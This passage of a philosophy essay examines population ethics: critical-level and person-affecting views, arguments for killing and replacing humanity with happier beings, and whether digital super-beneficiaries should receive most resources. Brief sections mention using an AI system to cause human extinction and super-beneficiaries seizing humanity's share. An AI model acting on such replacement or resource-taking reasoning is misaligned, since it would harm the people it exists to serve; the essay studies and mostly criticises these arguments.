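In Greaves's model, a fixed stock of resources is divided equally, and a bigger share always makes a person better off. On the momentary average view, the best population is one person. On the total view, it is larger, but not so large that lives are barely worth living. Under standard assumptions about how welfare depends on consumption, each person gets about twice the amount at which life would stop being worth living. Real people also produce things, and a very small society couldn't run a hospital or a school, so even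 on the average view the best real population would have more than one person.

Many people would resist the total view because they think the world already has enough people. They may say that each new person uses resources the rest of us need. Broome replies that existing people use resources too. If the demands of new people outweigh the good in their lives, the same must on average be true of existing people, and we should be glad to be rid of them. Hardly anyone is glad, so scarcity alone can't explain why we work so hard to keep people alive but don't think we must create more.

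### Critical levels

Critical-level views treat creating people and keeping them alive differently. We choose a welfare level, *c*, subtract it from each person's lifetime welfare, and add up the results: (*w*₁ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*). Adding a person then improves the world only if their lifetime welfare is above *c*. The total view is the special case in which *c* is zero. If *c* is higher, lives barely worth living count against a population, so even a vast number of them can't outweigh a smaller number of excellent lives.

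Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived a family of critical-level views from an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Roughly, this means that how well dead people lived, including the ancient Egyptians, should make no difference to how we rank the outcomes still open to us.

If we applied a critical level of 5 to the ten people's welfare at one moment, the tenth person would count as 1 − 5, or −4, and the world would be better without him. But these views normally concern whole lives, and then his death has a different effect. With a critical level of 50, the earlier lifetimes compare as follows:

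| What happens to the tenth person | Lifetime average | Total | Critical-level sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lives his whole life | 76 | 760 | 260 |
| Someone kills him halfway through | 74 | 740 | 240 |
| Someone kills him, and the others gain 3 each | 76.7 | 767 | 267 |
| He never exists | 80 | 720 | 270 |

On all three views, killing him makes things worse unless the others gain enough. The views differ on whether it was good that he was born. On the critical-level view, his life counts as −10, so the world would have been better if he had never existed. But the view subtracts 50 however long he lives, so killing him only removes welfare that would have offset part of that subtraction.

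This is uncomfortable to tell someone whose life is worth living, but it isn't a reason to shorten his life. Killing him could still raise the critical-level sum by preventing his children's births. If he would have three children with lifetimes worth 40, the sum would be 230, and killing him before they were born would make it 240. The total view avoids this problem because children whose lives are worth living always add to the total.

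A critical-level view can also imply that creating someone miserable is better than creating people with modestly good lives, which most people would find hard to accept. Tarsney and colleagues illustrate the same problem for the average view with an example of ten people whose lifetimes are worth 10 each. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 each lowers it to 8.5. With a critical level of 5, the miserable person counts as −6 and the other two as −8 together, so the critical-level view also favours creating the miserable person.

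Lowering the critical level makes this less likely but brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Another option is to say that an extra person at any of a wide range of levels makes the world neither better nor worse, but Broome argues that this can't mean equally good. If a world with an extra person at 40 and a world with the same person at 60 were both exactly as good as a world without that person, they would be as good as each other, but the one at 60 is plainly better. At most one level can be neutral in that sense, and wherever we put it, adding people with worthwhile lives below it will count as making the world worse.

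## Killing everyone and replacing them with happier people

On the total view, killing someone with good years ahead is a loss because it removes the welfare in those years from the total, but another person's equally good years would make up for it. If someone killed the tenth islander and created a person whose life was as good as the rest of his would have been, the world would be no worse. The same would be true if someone killed and replaced all ten.

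Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, wrote that many philosophers reject total utilitarianism partly because of what he called the Replacement Argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive, as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes several versions of this scenario. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future would then contain more welfare, though possibly only slightly more. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering, and their replacements have slightly more welfare than they did.

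### Why the total view approves

The total view adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. A life with more good than bad raises the sum, a life with more bad than good lowers it, and a life that never begins adds nothing. The sum doesn't depend on whose welfare it is or when they enjoy it.

Suppose eight billion people are alive and each has 40 units of welfare still to come. Someone can kill them all painlessly and create eight billion others with 41 units each. Whatever happens after that is equally good either way, and there are no other options. The case for killing everyone then goes as follows:

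1. The welfare people have already enjoyed is the same whatever the killer does, so we can ignore it.
2. If everyone lives, the future contains 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion units.
3. If the killer replaces everyone, it contains 8 billion × 41 = 328 billion units.
4. The outcome with the larger sum is better, so replacement is better.
5. An act is right if and only if no available act would lead to a larger sum.
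6. So killing everyone is right, and sparing them is wrong.

The fifth step is the extra claim that turns the total view, which only ranks outcomes, into utilitarianism. Someone who holds the total view and accepts a constraint on killing can reject this step, but they would still have to consider it good if a plague led to the same replacement.

The victims' welfare counts fully in this argument, since their loss is the whole 320 billion, but the welfare of people who don't exist yet outweighs it. In the earlier bypass example, the commuters would be worse off if the city left the twelve houses standing. If the killer spares us, the happier people will never exist, so none of them will be worse off.

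### The same objection to negative utilitarianism

Utilitarians have long used a similar argument against negative utilitarianism, the rival view that we should only minimize suffering. Painlessly killing all sentient beings would end suffering on Earth, so a negative utilitarian would apparently have to approve of it, even in a paradise where the only remaining suffering was mild and brief. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English three years later. Knutsson calls it the elimination argument.

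Many philosophers who use the elimination argument are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson argues that the elimination argument gives them no reason to prefer their own theory, because the replacement argument against traditional utilitarianism is at least as persuasive. Traditional utilitarians would also have to approve of killing everyone without replacement if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. Knutsson doesn't think such a future is far-fetched, since most sentient beings are animals and he believes most animals have bad lives.

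He finds the traditional theory's implications worse. We often accept killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander, but we don't normally accept killing to create extra happiness. Suppose the future contains 150 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and a replacement population would have 300 of happiness and 200 of suffering. The balance would rise from 50 to 100, so a traditional utilitarian would approve of the killing. A negative utilitarian would not, because suffering would double.

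Knutsson's comparison with the police officer is weak, though, because the officer shoots someone who threatens others, while the people in paradise threaten nobody. Killing them all to prevent a pinprick isn't like euthanasia either, because they want to live. Knutsson can reply that they lose nothing good, since he thinks positive welfare doesn't exist. When he examines his own best moments, he finds mainly relief and nothing above neutral. Most of us are more confident than he is that we have enjoyed something. But he argues convincingly for the more modest point that anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could justify killing everyone needs to explain why killing everyone is more acceptable when slightly happier people replace them.

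### Side effects and trustworthiness

Utilitarians often defend their theory against alarming examples by pointing to side effects. Delon, in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, reports that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought the main reason against murder was the terror it would cause other people. This reason would not apply if everyone died at once and without warning, because nobody would be left to be frightened or grieve.

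The risk of failure is a better reason. If the killer kills everyone but fails to create the new beings, all 320 billion units are lost. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 320/328, or about 97.6 per cent. But if the new beings would have 80 units each, the chance only needs to be above 50 per cent.

Replacing everyone is also usually worse than adding the new people to the existing population. If the killer can create eight billion new people without harming anyone, the future contains 648 billion units, far more than replacement would produce. A utilitarian would therefore favour killing us only if the two populations could not both exist, for instance because they needed the same resources.

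Knutsson says utilitarians have tactical reasons to compromise with people who don't share their aims. He discusses artificial intelligence because he thinks it is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction and could leave many new sentient beings behind. A traditional utilitarian would plausibly do best to develop it carefully and peacefully, but some future agent might be so confident in a system's values that using it to kill everyone would have the highest expected value. The reasons for compromise and caution are good reasons to expect that no utilitarian will ever face the choice, but they would no longer count against the killing if one did.

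R. M. Hare and other utilitarians have a subtler reply. They think we get better results by developing good characters and following firm rules than by calculating the consequences of every act. Other people would probably notice if someone was open to killing everyone, and they would be right not to trust that person. So a good utilitarian would become someone who would never kill everyone.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't change which act is right. Suppose a ruler who has trained herself in this way refuses to replace humanity when doing so would produce slightly more welfare. On Hare's theory, she has the best possible character, and it has led her to do the wrong thing. Knutsson also argues that utilitarians should calculate when the stakes are this high. That is less persuasive, because a mistake in the calculation would be catastrophic too.

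### Singer's moral ledger

Another reply is that death causes a harm that a new person's happiness can't make up for. Peter Singer thinks this harm lies in the aims that death thwarts. He developed his view while writing about farm animals. Some defenders of meat argue that eating animals is good for them, because otherwise nobody would breed them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument, since it assumes that we can make up for killing one animal by raising another.

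Singer accepts that beings that are not self-conscious are replaceable, and he later recognized that this must include human fetuses and newborn infants. But he thinks persons are different because they want to go on living. He once suggested applying the total view to beings that are not self-conscious and counting only the welfare of those who already exist when beings are self-conscious. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) notes that he dropped this combination in the second edition of his book *Practical Ethics*, so he needed another way to protect persons.

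The legal philosopher Herbert Hart raised a problem for utilitarians, who accept that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. He asked why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh it too. If we killed a woman who wanted to live and created a man who wanted to live just as much, his satisfied desire would seem to make up for her thwarted one.

Singer answered with what he calls the debit view of preferences. When we create a desire, we enter a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Suppose the woman's desire to live counts for 50. Killing her leaves a debit of 50. Creating the man adds another debit of 50, and letting him live cancels that one, but hers remains.

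Jeff McMahan criticizes the view that satisfying a desire only returns us to neutral in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025). He argues that since we begin life without desires, satisfying them could then never make our lives good. Even a life without a single disappointment would only be neutral, and every other life would be worse.

Thirst makes the debit view seem plausible because we want water only if we are going to be alive. McMahan contrasts such desires with what the philosopher Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a novel or see our children grow up. It is good for us to develop and fulfil such desires, so it should also be good when a new person does.

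Singer saw that the debit view seems to make having children wrong, since every child will have some desires that nobody can satisfy. He therefore added that happiness and other goods, such as love and knowledge, have value even when nobody already wants them. McMahan argues that this addition makes persons replaceable again.

Suppose a child will have 100 units of happiness and 30 units of unavoidable frustration. If it is all right to have the child, then 100 units of happiness can outweigh 30 of frustration, leaving 70. Now suppose that killing the woman removes 50 units of happiness and that we count her thwarted desire to live as a loss of 300, or 350 in total. Six new people like the child would add 420, outweighing the loss. Singer could avoid this conclusion by saying that no amount of happiness ever outweighs a thwarted desire. But then the child's 100 units couldn't outweigh the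 30 either, and having children would be wrong.

Singer had already conceded part of this in a reply to commentators. He wrote that the debit view defeats only the claim that we may replace someone with a being whose life is just as good. It doesn't show that we may never kill someone to replace them with a being whose life is much better. He also acknowledged that the debit view has problems, and he has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, judging acts only by the happiness and suffering they lead to. According to Delon, hedonistic utilitarianism makes persons replaceable too, though less easily than other animals, because their lives are richer and their deaths have more side effects.

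### Accepting the conclusion

Utilitarians could also accept the replacement argument. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written enthusiastically about wiser and happier beings taking our place. He imagines a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson, who translated the passage, knows of no place where Tännsjö recommends killing all humans to bring this about, and thinks he may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind.

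*Rescuing conservatism*, by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. This bias gives one reason to resist replacing people with happier ones. Most parents would share it, since they would be appalled by an offer to swap their child for a slightly happier one.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post by a utilitarian, argues that this is just status quo bias, the irrational preference for things as they are. It also argues that either way of counting the loss of the original has odd results. If it counts once, as a loss of 1,000 units, we should still swap a child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. If it keeps counting for as long as the original would have lasted, then replacing a barely happy immortal with a slightly happier person, and repeating this every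 hundred years, would count as making things worse each time. The world of extremely happy people we eventually reach would then be worse than the one we started with.

Someone like Cohen can answer that a large enough improvement sometimes justifies a loss, and that we should reject only small improvements. The accusation of bias isn't very convincing either. If people objected only because they dislike change, they should also dislike the idea of their grandchildren being happier than they are and eventually taking their place. Hardly anyone minds that, so the objection to replacing everyone seems to be about the killing.

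People who accept replacement because only the sum of welfare matters must also accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the other well-known problem with the total view. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original statement, which starts from a population of at least ten billion people with very good lives. If ten billion people have a welfare of 100 each, the total is one trillion, and two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each would double it. *Repugnance and replacement*, an online essay on theories of population, points out that moving to the larger population could also involve killing the original people. Their replacements would not need to be happier.

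Parfit and many others find this unacceptable, but it is hard to avoid. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts it, partly because of an argument about three worlds:

| World | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million |

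A+ seems better than A because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+ because it has more welfare and shares it equally. It follows that Z is better than A, even though everyone in Z has a life only slightly better than one barely worth living.

### Strong person-affecting views and the non-identity problem

The total view can favour replacement because it counts the welfare of people who will exist only if someone creates them. On a strong person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Killing and replacing everyone would be terrible for the eight billion people alive now. On the usual version of this view, it wouldn't be better for the new people, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Replacement is therefore worse on this view, however happy the new people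 would be.

Most of us want to say this about Suboptimal Earth, but the strong view has trouble with other cases. Suppose a couple knows that any child they have will feel nothing but pain. The same reasoning implies that existing wouldn't be worse for the child than never existing, so the child's suffering would be no reason against having it, which is very hard to believe.

Parfit found another difficulty, called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a short, modestly good life, or wait two months and have a child with a long and excellent one. These would be different children because they would come from different eggs and sperm. If she doesn't wait, her child still has a life worth living, and that child would not have existed if she had waited. Nobody is worse off, yet it seems she should have waited. Parfit thought not waiting was as bad as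 refusing to cure an existing fetus of a condition that would shorten its life by the same amount.

The same problem arises for whole countries. A policy that uses up resources also changes which people meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the people who suffer from the shortages may exist only because of the policy. On a strong person-affecting view, we then have no reason to care how the policy affects them, as long as their lives are worth living.

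Singer took the non-identity problem to support replaceability. If creating a better life can matter just as much as improving an existing one, perhaps a new life can make up for one we end. McMahan replies that the woman in Parfit's case will have one child whatever she decides, while a killer who replaces someone adds a person who would not otherwise have existed. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each adds sixty years of life, but we surely have a stronger reason to save the 20-year-old. We can therefore agree with Parfit about the woman without accepting that we may kill and replace people.

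### Extending a life or creating a new one

On a weak person-affecting view, total welfare matters, but it also counts against an outcome if someone is worse off than they could have been. Arrhenius (2008) calls this Comparativism in *Life Extension versus Replacement*. If we never create the new people, they are not worse off in this sense, so the view seems to favour the people who already exist.

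Arrhenius tests it and other views by asking whether we should extend one life or create another. In one of his examples, a couple's child will live for eighty good years if they have no more children. If they have a second child, the second will live for eighty good years, but the first will live for only forty-one. Suppose each good year is worth 1 unit, and the weak view subtracts 1 more for every unit that someone loses:

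| | First child | Second child | Total | Weak view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the first child's life | 80 | Never exists | 80 | 80 |
| Have a second child | 41 | 80 | 121 | 121 − 39 = 82 |

The total view strongly favours having the second child. The weak view still favours it slightly, even though the first child loses nearly half of his life. To get the opposite result, we would have to subtract more than 41/39 (about 1.05) units for each unit he loses.

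A critical-level view also makes new lives harder to justify, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each person. With a critical level of 40, extending the first child's life scores 80 − 40 = 40, and having the second scores 121 − (2 × 40) = 41. The level would have to be above 41 to protect the first child, but then creating someone who would enjoy forty good years would make the world worse.

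This view would also protect the first child for the wrong reason. Suppose the couple will have a second child anyway. They can let the first live to 80 and have another who lives to 41, or let the first die at 41 and have a different child who lives to 80. The critical-level sums are the same, but only the second option leaves anyone worse off than they could have been. The weak person-affecting view takes this into account and favours letting the first child live to 80.

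The weak view also rules out the replacement in Suboptimal Earth when the gain is small. If a killer replaces eight billion people who each had 40 units of welfare to come, the view counts their lost welfare twice. Eight billion new people would therefore need more than 80 units each, rather than more than 40, for the replacement to be better. On this view, replacement would still be better if they had 90 each, or if there were sixteen billion of them with 41 each.

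Giving each loss more weight doesn't solve the problem. Arrhenius shows that for any finite weight, the welfare of enough new people would make up for the losses. In his example, ten people could have a welfare of 10 each, for a value of 100. Alternatively, they could have a welfare of 1 each alongside two hundred new people who also have 1. The total is then 210, and subtracting the 90 units that the original people lose leaves 120. The second outcome is better on the weak view, although the original people have lost nine-tenths of their welfare and nobody has a life as good as theirs would have been.

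We could say instead that no amount of welfare for new people can make up for a loss to someone who will exist whatever we choose. Arrhenius replies with a choice between two policies that would lead to different people being born. The first would produce a vast future population with excellent lives, but an existing person would suffer one more pinprick. The second would spare her the pinprick, but the future people would have lives barely worth living. If her loss takes absolute priority, we must choose the second policy, which is absurd.

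*Repugnance and replacement* shows how differently these views can treat a much larger replacement, in this case by artificial minds:

| Future | 8 billion humans alive now | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | None | 1,008 trillion |
| Humans with servants | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each | 2,026 trillion |
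| Replacement | 10 each, because they die early | Never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 each | About 110,000 trillion |

The total view favours replacement by a huge margin, as do the average view, critical-level views with any ordinary critical level, and many person-affecting views. A strong person-affecting view that counts only people who exist whatever we choose favours the future with servants, because that is best for the eight billion. This view protects existing humans but gives no weight to the ten trillion minds whose lives are barely worth living.

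A view based on the economist Partha Dasgupta's work does better. It rules out any future that is worse than another with the same number of people, then picks whichever remaining future is best for those who exist in all of them. The future with servants and the replacement future both contain 11.008 trillion people, counting the artificial minds, so the view rules out the one with servants. It then picks the future with humans alone over the replacement future, because that is better for the eight billion. But if the replacement future contained one more artificial mind, the numbers would differ and the view would favour the servants again, and a decision about trillions of lives shouldn't depend on one extra mind.

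McMahan doesn't think ranking outcomes can solve the problem. He gives more weight to an existing person's interest in living than to the good of creating someone new, but he admits that enough new people could still outweigh that interest. He therefore relies on a constraint against killing, and since he doesn't think constraints are absolute, he allows that replacing a person could be permissible in extreme circumstances. The constraint also wouldn't rule out replacement without killing, which would happen if humans freely chose to have fewer children and happier beings slowly took their place.

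## Sharing resources with beings that benefit far more than humans

A constraint against killing doesn't give anyone food or land. If other beings could benefit more than humans from all the world's resources, humans might lose everything even if no one attacked them.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued against utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining "utility monsters", beings who gain far more welfare from whatever we give them than we lose by giving it up. Suppose an apple is worth 1 unit of welfare to you and 100 to the monster. A utilitarian counts each unit equally, whoever receives it, and so would give the monster the apple, and then the next one. The utilitarian would even let you starve if the monster gained more from your last apples than you lost by dying.

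Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. But he thought a very large population could have the same effect. If a million contented beings could live on what you eat, a utilitarian would have to feed them instead, even if none of them was happier than you.

### Why digital minds might benefit more

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that beings like Nozick's monster could really exist as digital minds, which are computer systems with experiences and desires of their own. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary" rather than a "monster", which they consider a rude name for someone with great needs or a wonderful life.

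"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might benefit more from resources than humans do. For example, they may need less energy to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds could also run faster than brains, so one might experience thousands of years of life in a calendar year.

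Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more than humans do. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all the offspring it would have had, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers wouldn't have to build digital minds with the same imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what you want, they could also build minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It is hard to believe that such a mind would have a wonderful life, and some theories of welfare don't count desires like this. But needing few resources and thinking fast would matter on almost any theory that gives digital minds moral status.

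Shulman and Bostrom also list the ease of copying software among the reasons digital minds could benefit far more than humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses a population's total welfare with how efficiently each member turns resources into welfare. A large population can have a lot of welfare even if its members are no more efficient than humans. The objection is right about the definition, but large numbers are enough to create the problem Parfit described.

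The number of digital minds may also matter sooner than the capacity of any one of them. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, who gave a median probability of 50 per cent that someone will create a digital mind by 2050. Assuming that the first one arrives by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. Most doubted that individuals with over a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years. The sample probably included too many people who consider the subject important, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

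### When they already exist

One response is not to create super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a moral reason not to create beings whose claims would be so much stronger than ours, and on a person-affecting view, we have no duty to create them. But these arguments don't cover what we should do if such beings already exist. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful.

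Many deontologists would say that we needn't give away everything we own, and that nobody may take it from us. These rights protect people who own enough to live on. Everyone else might depend on public money, and ordinary ideas of equality may not protect them.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has £200 billion a year for a basic income, or £20,000 each. A human needs £10,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs £100. If 90 million digital minds become citizens and the money is still split equally, each citizen gets £2,000. That is too little for a human to live on but twenty times what a digital mind needs.

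The forum post has a good reply, which is that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people think this is unfair. If the country pays each citizen the minimum they need, it spends £100 billion on the humans and £9 billion on the digital minds, and it can easily afford both.

This stops working when there are more than a billion digital minds, because the country can no longer pay for everyone. Every £10,000 that keeps one human alive could then keep a hundred digital minds alive instead. If their lives matter as much as ours, this is the drug case again with a hundred on one side. Limited aggregation would stop any number of trivial pleasures from outweighing the human's life, but it doesn't protect the human here, because the digital minds' lives are also at stake. People who would save five strangers rather than one seem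 committed to saving the digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest preventing this situation by limiting how many digital minds anyone may create. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, we would restrict its use. We might also stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. Applying similar rules to digital minds needn't be discrimination, because we would accept them for ourselves. That seems right, though the rules would have to be in place before the population grew.

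Favouring humans just because they are human would be harder to justify. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. We could say instead that we owe more to those who share our lives, just as states help their own citizens before foreigners. But a digital assistant who had worked with us for years might then have a stronger claim than a human on the other side of the world.

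### A share of one ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich.

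The figure for utilitarians follows from simple arithmetic, but it makes the sacrifice sound smaller than it is. If all the resources could support a quadrillion happy digital minds, the human share could have supported 100 billion of them, over twelve times the number of people now alive. A strict utilitarian would consider that a terrible waste, even though it is only 0.01% of the total.

The figure for humans depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving our lives. Suppose a typical life today is worth 10 units, and each tenfold increase in income adds 1. If the future economy is a million times richer than ours and the human population stays the same, having all of it would raise the value of a human life to 16 units. With 0.01 per cent of it, people would still be a hundred times richer than we are, but their lives would be worth 12 units, only 75 per cent as much. If no amount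 of wealth could raise the value of a human life above 13, that 0.01 per cent would be about 92 per cent as good for humans as having everything.

Shulman and Bostrom don't explain their reasoning on this. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also makes this criticism, and adds that Bostrom has suggested elsewhere that future people might find expensive new ways to be very happy. Still, a hundred times today's income would be a very good result for nearly everyone, whatever percentage we attach to it.

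The compromise is most attractive before anyone knows who will win. People who aren't sure which moral theory is true can treat it as a hedge, and people who disagree can accept it to avoid a fight. But once super-beneficiaries control the resources, a utilitarian among them would have a reason to take our share as well. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to keep the agreement. They recognize that shaping someone's desires in advance may be wrong, just as many people think it would be wrong for parents to genetically engineer their children's desires. They reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some desires.

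"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" defends reserving a share of resources for humans by noting that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. But societies don't protect all of these for the same reason. Conservationists want white rhinos to continue to exist, and may be satisfied if a healthy herd survives. Old people each have an individual claim to support, so a government could not justify letting half of them starve by pointing out that plenty were left.

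### Replacing one person at a time

In the basic income example, digital minds and humans compete for resources after both exist. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) considers a choice about which beings will exist in the future, so nobody has to starve. Suppose the resources that would support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Hong uses the name "Beneficent Replacement" for the claim that replacing the human with the ten always makes the world better.

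If we start with a future of a hundred humans, making this swap once leaves 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries. If every swap makes the future better, and anything better than an improved future is also better than the original, then a hundred swaps lead to a better future with no humans.

The total and average views both favour every swap. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, would eventually stop feeding a single monster. A simple version of prioritarianism adds up the square roots of people's welfare. Raising someone from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the value of the world, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. The monster would eventually be so well off that more food would add little value.

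But each of Hong's super-beneficiaries is a new individual, whose whole life adds to the sum. If a human life is worth 1 and a super-beneficiary's is worth 100, the swaps have these results:

| Future population | Total | Average | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99 humans, 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,099 | about 10 | 199 |
| 50 humans, 500 super-beneficiaries | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
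| 1,000 super-beneficiaries | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Even if we gave no weight to welfare above the human maximum, ten lives at that maximum would count for more than one. With the numbers in the table, a critical-level view also favours the swaps as long as its critical level is below 111. A higher level would imply that even a super-beneficiary's life makes the world worse. Among the views Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views do not favour the swaps. On those views, the two futures are incomparable, so the one without humans is not worse.

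Someone could reply that the human species has value of its own, or that consequences aren't all that matters. Hong thinks both replies might be correct. But he wants to show that even people who care only about welfare and consequences can object to replacing humanity, because he would like them to be on our side.

### Hong's alternative

Hong applies the prioritarian idea to groups instead of individuals. To calculate the value of a world, we add up the welfare within each group, apply a function such as the square root to each group's total, and then add the results. An extra unit of welfare therefore improves the world less when it goes to a group that already has more.

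Hong supports this with examples such as a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, or 500 in total. The mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each, or 1,000 in total, but would wipe out the bears. Many people think the reserve is better. Hong thinks this is because the bears would otherwise lose everything as a group, while humans already have plenty.

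Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. If humans get *x* per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries get *y* per cent, then under the square-root version, we should maximize √(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100.

1. If we give humans slightly more, the value of their group rises at a rate of 1/(2√*x*).
2. If we give super-beneficiaries slightly more, the value of theirs rises at a rate of √1000/(2√*y*).
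3. At the best split, the two rates are equal, because otherwise we could do better by moving resources to the side with the higher rate.
4. They are equal when *y* = 1000*x*, so *x* = 100/1001, or about 0.1.

Humans therefore get about 0.1 per cent of the resources. This share shrinks as super-beneficiaries get better at using resources. If they were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01 per cent, which is also Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

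If we use logarithms, we maximize log(1000*y*) + log(*x*), which equals log(1000) + log(*y*) + log(*x*). The log(1000) term is constant, so it doesn't affect the best split. The best split is the one that makes *x* times *y* as large as possible, which is 50 per cent each.

The difference between 0.1 and 50 per cent is large, and we cannot tell from Hong's argument which function is right. The square root also gives humanity little protection. The best split has a value of about 316.4, compared with 316.2 if humans get nothing, so losing every human would reduce the value of the world by about one part in 2,000. With logarithms, no finite gain to the super-beneficiaries could make up for reducing the human group's welfare to zero.

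### Which groups count

Hong's theory also depends on how we divide people into groups. If each person is a group of one, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it ranks worlds as the total view does. Both views would let super-beneficiaries replace us.

The number of groups matters too, because the logarithmic version gives every group an equal share. If humans formed two groups and super-beneficiaries formed one, humans would get two-thirds. If humans formed one group and there were ninety-nine kinds of super-beneficiary, humans would get 1 per cent. Both humans and super-beneficiaries could increase their share by emphasising their differences to be counted as more groups.

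Hong suggests that a division between groups usually matters when it helps explain large differences in welfare. Race and gender can meet this test in an unequal society, and so can the division between humans and super-beneficiaries, whereas the first letter of a surname doesn't. The test is sensible, but Hong recognizes that someone could exploit it by defining a group as everybody with exactly Bob's level of welfare, which might include only Bob.

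He replies that we should reject such groups because nobody thinks a benefit is more valuable just because it goes to someone as happy as Bob. On his account, we need opinions about how to share resources before we can decide which groups matter. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that humans deserve a share, since that person can also doubt that humans are a group that matters.

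Dividing people into groups can also seem to create value. Hong imagines a group with 1,000 units of welfare that slightly oppresses its bald members, splitting it into two groups with 500 and 499 units. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, while the square roots of 500 and 499 add up to about 44.7, so adding square roots would absurdly count the oppression as an improvement.

Hong therefore holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The oppression then doesn't make the world better, but he admits that it doesn't make it worse either. He accepts this because incomparability also means we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries. If we do create them, both groups will have existed whatever happens next, so we can compare sharing the world with letting humanity die out, and sharing is better.

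This protects humanity less than it first seems to. Under the theory, we should share with super-beneficiaries once they exist, but a future in which they replace us is incomparable with one in which we never create them, so being replaced doesn't count as worse.

Hong's theory also makes history relevant. If ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, it could be better to give a chocolate bar today to a non-Egyptian than to an equally well-off Egyptian. Hong thinks this is less troubling than the Egyptian objection to the average view because it doesn't count against anyone being born. Hong also thinks past injustice should sometimes affect how we share things now, though this is more persuasive as a case for reparations than as a defense of the chocolate example.

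He also worries about a world with a few extremely happy royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If the function favours small groups strongly enough, creating one more royal with an ordinary life could be better than doubling everyone else's welfare. This doesn't happen with his square root or logarithm, where doubling the larger group's welfare is still better. But the possibility limits how strongly the theory can protect small groups.

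### The human group and the people in it

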